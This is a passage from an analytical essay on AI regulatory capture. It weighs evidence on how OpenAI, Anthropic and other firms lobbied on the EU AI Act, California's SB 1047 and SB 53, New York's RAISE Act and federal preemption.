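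Neither explanation of his first proposal fits this reversal well. If he wanted a licence to keep out competitors, he had more reason to want one in 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others were close behind. He also had more reason if he feared the models, since OpenAI had said early that year that its models were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. That ability is very close to one of the two he had suggested as a threshold. Politics explains the change better, because senators of both parties liked the idea of a licence in 2023 and the Trump administration did not.

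### The objections of 2023

Some people at the hearing objected. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a regular critic of AI companies, agreed with Altman about licensing but warned of regulatory capture, in which heavy burdens "keep out the little players". He also told the senators that Altman's fear seemed sincere. Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. The established companies already disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM, which built AI tools for business customers, did not want a new agency and thought the law should govern particular uses of AI rather than the models.

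The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in an essay that June, casting the company heads who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. He called licensing a "colossally dumb idea". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if their campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Hassabis rejected the charge.

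Each of these critics had something to lose from a licence. Andreessen's firm invested in AI startups, Ng ran a fund that creates them, and Meta released open-weight models. None of them produced a document or a witness to show that Altman, Hassabis or Amodei had planned to exclude anyone. Their argument about the effects of licensing was much stronger, because a licence would have been hardest to reconcile with open models. The text of the proposal therefore supports a narrow version of the entrenchment claim, that licensing would have given closed frontier models an advantage over open models and later entrants. No developer gained that advantage, because the proposal did not become law.

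### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Union had been drafting its AI Act since 2021. The first draft regulated AI by its use. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, schooling or credit count as "high-risk", and their makers must document them, keep records and provide for human oversight. Later amendments could have put general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks, into that category whatever people used them for.

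OpenAI opposed those amendments, as TIME showed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), using documents it had obtained under freedom of information rules. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself. The paper described OpenAI's own safety measures at length and made several requests, most of which are consistent with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

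| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not be high-risk by default | Agrees. These models have a separate chapter, with light duties for most and heavier ones for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work | Agrees. Developers must mark AI-generated content instead |
| Exempt minor uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Mostly agrees. Systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks can escape, unless they profile people |
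| Allow quick safety updates without a lengthy new assessment | Mostly disagrees. Only changes that the developer planned and documented in advance escape, much as in the 2021 draft |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. The outcome did match OpenAI's requests, but that does not show that OpenAI caused it. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and the Commission had itself started from the idea of regulating uses. OpenAI also told TIME that it supported the separate category for powerful models, which brought duties it would have to meet.

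It is consistent to want a licence for dangerous future models and no extra paperwork for a program that drafts job advertisements. The white paper was also older than ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have changed its mind in the eight months before the hearing. But about a week after his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed to make those measures a legal minimum. The rules OpenAI resisted in Brussels would have bound it sooner than the one it welcomed in Washington.

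The Brussels documents are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation everywhere to crush smaller firms. They fit the kind of capture that weakens rules, which could still hurt small firms. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties belonged with companies that apply a general model to a high-risk purpose, and these are often much smaller than the companies that build the models. The lobbying could therefore shift costs from large firms to small ones without any mention of extinction.

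### The tier for "systemic risk"

ChatGPT made it hard to leave general-purpose models out of the Act altogether. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, the term then used for large models that others build on, with no exemption for small developers. In the autumn, negotiators discussed reserving the heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules on the models themselves, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on 10 November. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

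Two young companies were behind the French and German positions. Mistral, which former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers had founded in Paris that spring, published open-weight models. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced about $500 million in funding from investors including the software company SAP. Both wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Birhane and colleagues cite this as an example of the revolving door between government and industry.

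The companies and their governments made both accusations at once, arguing that strict rules would hamper European firms and so entrench the American ones. Reuters reported that the three governments did not want their code to bind only the largest providers, most of them American, because customers might then trust the smaller ones less. If they were right, a safety rule can benefit the firms it binds.

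The compromise of December 2023 created two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also supply technical documentation, though the Act exempts many open-source developers. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The preamble to the Act mentions chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves, dangers like those Altman had described to the Senate. Warnings of catastrophe had thus influenced a binding law by 2024.

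The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers may dispute the presumption, and the Commission may designate smaller models or move the threshold. By late 2023 few models were clearly above it, GPT-4 among them. Reaching the threshold has since become much cheaper. About 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much arithmetic in three months at 40 per cent of peak speed, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. Most startups would never spend that on one model, but an ambitious one could, as Altman had implied when he said that any such figure would have to move. Mistral raised €385 million in the month of the compromise, in a round that Andreessen's firm led.

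So Mistral had good reason to expect that the heavier duties would reach it. But the threshold applied to the American leaders first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they designed it. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament concluded that the talk of European champions had served American interests. But Microsoft invested only €15 million, and Mistral's objections predated the announcement.

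The worst predictions have not come true so far. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general models, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself. Mistral raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of about €11.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. It might have grown faster without the Act, but nobody can observe that. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, but its main complaint was about data protection law, which did not arise from fears of catastrophe.

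### The code of practice and the delay

The Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that decline must still comply.

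Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code of practice, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code went far beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development of frontier AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts of the code harmed innovation. xAI had entered the market late, so rules that entrench established companies should hurt it, yet it accepted the duties that came from catastrophe warnings and objected to the ones about copyright.

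Google signed the code while warning that it and the Act could slow Europe's AI industry, and several signatories already published similar safety policies, so signing does not show enthusiasm. Meta's refusal to sign fits the narrow version of the entrenchment claim, under which safety rules most burden companies that give their models away, but Mistral also gave models away and signed.

Critics on the left objected to the code's omissions. Birhane and colleagues report that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. It still required companies to address four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies had lobbied against the rights provisions, so warnings of catastrophe may have helped them by giving the drafters other provisions to insist on. But it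 is at least as likely that the drafters thought rights belonged under the Act's high-risk rules, which already cover them.

The EU next postponed those high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked it to delay both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models by two years. That November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

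The companies won a delay for the rules on hiring, credit and schooling, which have little to do with catastrophe. The Commission had not proposed postponing the duties on systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. The main argument for the delay was that the rules hampered industry, but the companies were objecting to paperwork and missing technical standards, in rules that were not written out of fear of extinction. The episode shows how effective the claim of harm to industry can be in politics, but it gives little evidence about whether catastrophe warnings damage anyone.

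### "Regulation stifles innovation"

The hampering claim also turns up often in the news stories that Birhane and colleagues coded for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew 25 of the stories at random from 100 articles the team had gathered for its own discussions. They sampled the other 75 from 181 relevant Reuters articles, which they had narrowed down from more than 24,000 Google News results for coverage around the final talks on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

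Two researchers independently marked which mechanisms of capture each article described, including lobbying, political donations, hype and the disregard of existing laws. At first, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44 and none of the same mechanisms in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final count of 249 instances therefore depends on their judgement, and another team might have reached a different count.

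Forty-nine articles contained an argument that the team thought served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 per cent of all articles, complaints about red tape in 15 per cent and appeals to competitiveness in 12 per cent. The team sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which consists of warnings about catastrophe. This is modest evidence against the entrenchment claim, because if the leading companies had been using fear to win protective rules, one might expect some trace of it in coverage of the British summit, which was largely about such dangers.

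It is modest because of the team's method. The researchers built their list partly from studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies, which mostly fought regulation, so readers using it will more easily notice a company resisting a rule than one asking for a rule that hurts its rivals. Lobbying also appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the team's own collection but in 3 per cent of those from Reuters, so the choice of articles largely determined how common lobbying seemed.

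A sample of news stories cannot measure how much capture there is, because reporters miss most private meetings and print what they find newsworthy. It also cannot show that any attempt worked, because that would require comparing laws that companies lobbied on with similar laws that they left alone. The researchers say they did not measure causes. One of them told the University of Edinburgh, in *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the public's loss of influence.

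### Safety as an argument against law

Companies can also use the language of safety to resist regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that code can reduce the law's burden on a company. They argue that safety techniques do this when officials accept them in place of binding rules. Their best example is the evaluation, a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities. Leading developers have promised to add safeguards if their evaluations find such abilities, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. Yet OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that the science of these tests was "nascent", and Amodei gave the same reason in 2024 for not regulating "too prescriptively, too early" in California.

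The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can revise its own policy in a week if a test turns out to be useless, whereas a legislature may take years. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail or that the companies are lying, and their evidence, mostly public statements, could not establish a motive. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related complaint that the US government accepted safety arrangements led by the companies' own experts, and that much of the industry then fought even a narrow safety bill.

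If this reading is right, warnings help the companies in a way that neither accusation describes. Talk of grave danger makes the developers' expertise seem indispensable, and the government sets up a testing institute with their help but never passes a binding law. The AI Act is a partial exception because it legally requires evaluations of models with systemic risk.

Yew and Judge also trace the Act's exemption for open-source AI to a request from Google, which told the Commission in 2021 that open-source software was critically important to innovation and should be out of scope. The final exemption is narrower than Google's request, since it does not cover prohibited or high-risk uses, and open models are still subject to the duties on systemic risk. Still, Google had asked for protection for open-source developers two years before LeCun, who was defending them, accused the head of Google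 DeepMind of trying to capture the industry.

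## State safety laws in California and New York, 2024 to 2025

American states acted on warnings of catastrophe before Congress did. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. These bills best fit Sacks's charge that Anthropic had caused a "state regulatory frenzy". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), his quarrel with the company was as much about state rules as federal ones.

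Lawmakers rewrote all three bills heavily on the way, so the accusations have to be tested against particular versions.

| Version | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or of similar ability | Certify the model as safe under penalty of perjury, or adopt strict safeguards; publish uniform prices | 10% of development cost, then 30%; courts could order deletion of the model |
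| SB 1047, as passed | Models above 10²⁶ operations that also cost more than $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit; no release if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or imminent danger |
| SB 53, as signed | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and risk summaries; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
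| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours; no release if the risk is unreasonable | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Close to SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

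### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he had published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the bill as it stood in March 2024. It would have required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out certain abilities, such as helping to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage by cyberattack. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

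The March draft also covered any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and it set no minimum cost. As training became cheaper, a startup could have been covered without spending much, so the early fears for small firms had some basis.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it, dropped that clause. To be covered, a model had to exceed 10²⁶ training operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the duties only if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill also dropped the certificate under penalty of perjury and replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A developer that spent $200 million on computing for a model could still have owed up to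 $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

SB 1047 did not require a licence, so it was lighter than the licensing that Altman had proposed in 2023. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed the lack of a licensing requirement in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, where they called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

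In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, and argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to the exemption for small developers, whereas many of the bill's other opponents said the exemption did not work.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based the new bill on it. The version the Senate had passed 37 to 0 in May mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Assembly added the disclosure rules. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53*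 (2025), a staff analysis written for the final vote, Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors were still describing a draft under which companies would report to the attorney general, who could also change the definition of a covered developer. In the final text, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

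The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates developers in two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other facts. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn about it.

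A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the dangers from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law leaves out SB 1047's audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing dangerous models.

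Only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would earn that amount in about eight minutes. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its report would break the law but owe no such penalty, though its employees could still sue over retaliation.

### The RAISE Act

Two New York Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers amend it afterwards. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes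 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers got her to restore part of what she had cut, and City & State (2025) credited legislative leaders with strengthening her proposal.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the amended law went no further in substance than SB 53. New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a higher penalty for repeat violations and a new oversight office. These affect compliance but would not change which models a company could release. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot yet have harmed or protected anyone.

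Companies pressed for a lighter law in New York and got one, which resembles the weakening that Birhane and colleagues call capture. The companies would have had little reason to seek a lighter law if they had wanted a heavy one to keep out competitors.

### What companies and campaigners asked for

| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, even after the August amendments | Asked Newsom to accept federal agreements or the EU code as compliance |
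| Anthropic | Did not support the July text; in August, thought its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs | Endorsed it days before the final votes |
| Google | Opposed it as bad for California | On neither the list of supporters nor that of opponents |
| Meta | Opposed it, largely over open-weight models | On neither list |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it on behalf of startups and open models | On neither list; after the signing, warned that it might squeeze out startups |
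| Startup groups | Y Combinator and more than 130 founders opposed it; some small AI firms supported it | No startup group on the list of opponents; some small AI firms supported it |
| Safety groups | The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice co-sponsored it | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it |

Most of the large companies openly opposed SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter in which Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". If the leading companies had expected the law to protect them as a group, opposing it would have been against their own interests.

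OpenAI's opposition is the most telling, because Altman had asked for something stricter 15 months earlier. In its letter (OpenAI, 2024), the company argued that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the state's enforcement powers only to argue that the federal government should have them.

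A year later, OpenAI (2025) asked California to count a company as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice, both of which OpenAI had done. It also urged Newsom to exempt small developers, arguing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs. SB 53 grants a narrow form of the first request. The state may accept federal standards in place of its own incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict, but signing a voluntary agreement does not excuse a company from publishing its safety plan.

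Of the four developers, only Anthropic changed its position on SB 1047 after the amendments. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes and for lying about their safety plans, without dictating what the plans contained. It also asked lawmakers to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to give companies 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

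Two of Anthropic's requests support opposite views of its motives. It wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models but not lower it, which would have protected smaller companies. It also asked lawmakers to delete a clause requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. Wiener wrote the clause so that startups could buy access on the same terms as bigger customers. Anthropic argued that pricing was unrelated to catastrophe and that the clause might have unintended effects on the market. The argument is fair, but the clause would also have limited the deals Anthropic could offer for its own models.

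The committee dropped the division and the pricing clause and kept the 72-hour deadline. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". It said the burden was feasible for companies like itself and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones.

SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. Companies choose what goes into their safety plans, the state punishes them for hiding or misrepresenting those plans, and they have 15 days to report incidents. However, the law omits what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, that a developer should share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed a bill that suited it well and lacked the most expensive part of its own proposal. This weakens the endorsement as evidence of sacrifice, though Anthropic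 could hardly have stopped lawmakers from adding liability if they had wanted to.

Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act than its critics imply. When the bill passed in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote on X that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. After Hochul cut the bill back, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for it in the New York Times and called for a federal law.

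Trade associations whose members include the big developers were less accommodating. CCIA (2024), which represents Google and Meta among others, continued to oppose SB 1047 after the August amendments and opposed SB 53 the following year. So Google's and Meta's absence from the lists on SB 53 does not show that they were neutral. NetChoice (2024), another trade group, made the hampering claim in its simplest form when it asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that the catastrophes were "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy was real.

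### Who crosses the thresholds

In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that SB 1047 would hurt startups. The firm wrote that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, it noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised more than $100 million. But the bill counted the cost of computing for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on one.

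Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that at least three existing models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, exceeded 3×10²⁵ operations, up from none 16 months earlier. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but the developers had trained these three from scratch. The relevant threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the firm did not name any model above it. The companies behind the three models were also not startups in the ordinary sense.

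Developers don't have to publish their training figures in advance, so any count of covered companies is an estimate. When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had probably all passed both thresholds, 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue, and Meta had passed them or was about to. xAI earned little on its own, but the law includes affiliates' revenue, and xAI had merged with the social network X that March. Amazon and Microsoft earned far more than the revenue threshold and would be covered once they trained a large enough model, if they had not already. That makes five to seven American companies, all among the richest in the field.

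The revenue test also protects the kind of newcomer an incumbent would most fear. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the signing but had no product on the market. However large a model it trained, it would have had to meet only the short report requirement and the other light duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

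### A worked example

The legislature's staff estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost companies. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer needs a team of the same size to comply, and that the light duties cost a smaller developer $100,000 a year. The revenues of the three companies below Anthropic in the table are also invented.

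| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue if everyone had full duties | Cost as share of revenue under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its August 2026 rate | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Developer just above the threshold | $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Startup that trains a frontier model | $10 million | 20% | 1% |
| Startup that uses other companies' models | $10 million | 20% | 0 |

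Without the exemptions, complying with the law would take a fifth of a small startup's revenue and almost none of Anthropic's, as the entrenchment claim predicts. The exemptions remove most of that difference. A company just above the threshold still pays about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does, which gives Anthropic a real but small advantage. If compliance cost ten times as much, that company would pay 4 per cent of its revenue, enough to matter in a year when it was losing money.

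Such a company would spend far more on computing than on compliance. At the rental prices used earlier for the EU's threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A year's compliance at $2 million would add less than 1.5 per cent to that.

The law probably costs the leading companies even less than the example suggests. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 creates a level playing field by turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A company that already publishes a safety policy has little new to do, so the expense falls mainly on large competitors that have not written one. The claim that Anthropic was raising its rivals' costs would have been stronger in August 2024, when Anthropic complained that some companies still had no such policy. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Meta and xAI had published their own.

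### Costs that exemptions don't remove

A startup exempt from a law can still pay for it indirectly if it buys AI from a company the law covers. In the example, Anthropic could recover the whole $2 million by raising its prices 0.003 per cent, so a startup that spends $1 million a year on Claude would pay about $31 more.

A startup would suffer much more if its supplier had to withdraw a model. Andreessen Horowitz warned of this danger under SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from offering a model. SB 53 gives the state no such power. New York's original ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk might have had a similar effect, but it was dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

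Open-weight models are the more serious difficulty. SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor modified copies of it caused critical harm. As with Altman's licence, this would have been hardest for Meta, which cannot control Llama once people have downloaded it. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all support open AI development, wrote to Wiener asking him to change the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024). The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, argued that the bill would make startups rely more on proprietary systems. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, startups that had used them for free would have had to buy from its competitors.

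This is the most plausible way in which SB 1047 could have entrenched the makers of closed models, and the bill's exemptions did not rule it out. The final text limited the problem by applying the shutdown requirement only to copies that the developer controlled, and by treating anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning at the required scale as a developer in their own right. Google and OpenAI lobbied against the bill even though they would have gained customers, and Anthropic asked for lighter enforcement. SB 53 is much easier on open models. It requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but does not stop anyone from releasing them.

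Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The governor vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway, though they might have done so sooner if it had become law. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies China's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best model with downloadable weights.

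The other lasting worry is that thresholds will reach smaller companies over time. Andreessen Horowitz compared SB 1047 to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone. This was a reasonable objection to the March draft, but the final version kept the $100 million minimum even if the state changed the number of operations. As training became cheaper, models that cost less than that would have been exempt.

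SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so it will cover startups that can afford 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper. These startups would face only the lighter duties, because the heavier ones depend on revenue, which does not grow just because chips improve. Legislators can still lower the revenue threshold. The law requires the state to review its definitions every year from 2027, and its preamble says that models from smaller companies may one day need additional legislation. The text therefore gives grounds for fearing that a modest law will lead to a stricter one, although a future legislature would have to vote for it.

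### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

In California, an organisation "sponsors" a bill when it proposes the measure or helps a legislator write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power. The last two also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX fund that supported the Center for AI Safety.

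Sacks's supporters can trace a connection between the Center and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But the Center sponsored a bill that Anthropic declined to support in July 2024, and Anthropic then spent a month trying to remove parts of it. That disagreement is evidence against the claim that the safety groups were acting as a front for Anthropic.

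The coalition was also much wider than the AI safety movement. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union's state branch, the California Democratic Party and the University of California supported SB 53. So did Elicit, a startup that sells an AI research assistant, and several other small AI firms. Elicit grew out of a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, so its support is weak evidence of what startups in general thought.

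The order of events also counts against Sacks. Wiener published his outline ten months before Anthropic's first letter about SB 1047. Newsom commissioned the report that SB 53 is based on. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after the disclosure rules were already in it. When the legislature's staff checked their list of supporters the next day, it did not include the company. In New York, Bores and Gounardes got the legislature to pass a bill that Clark had criticised. A super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later spent money against Bores, not anyone at Anthropic.

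Sacks also spoke of state regulation in general. OpenAI, which shared his dislike of differing state laws, counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Many of them concerned subjects unrelated to warnings of catastrophe, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Anthropic did influence regulation, but more narrowly than Sacks claimed. It helped make California's rules lighter, more flexible and closer to its existing practice, and its public support helped Wiener answer critics who said that no serious AI company could accept his bill.

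## Federal law: overriding the states and Anthropic's draft bill, 2025 to 2026

Congress can override California's and New York's AI safety laws. Since 2025, much of the argument in Washington about AI has been over whether federal law should preempt state laws.

Most of the large companies say they want one national standard, but this is weak evidence of their motives. A firm that wants weak rules would like a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws. A firm that wants rules to keep out its rivals would also want a federal law, because a federal licence binds competitors in every state. The content of the standard distinguishes the two motives. It also matters whether the federal law is a floor, which states may build on, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed.

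If Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals, as Sacks's theory holds, it would defend state laws and resist a federal override, because complying with those laws takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Suppose all 50 states passed laws that each cost a large developer the $2 million a year assumed earlier for SB 53, with no overlap between them. The total of $100 million would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 20 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above California's threshold. In practice the gap would be far smaller, because one safety plan would satisfy most states. Anthropic did defend the state laws and resist an override in 2025, but in 2026 it gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden some of them.

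### The ten-year ban and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules to replace them. Seventeen Republican governors objected (Schneier on Security, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025), and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

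Most of the leading companies wanted federal law to override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to keep the ten-year ban. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, took the same side that December, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

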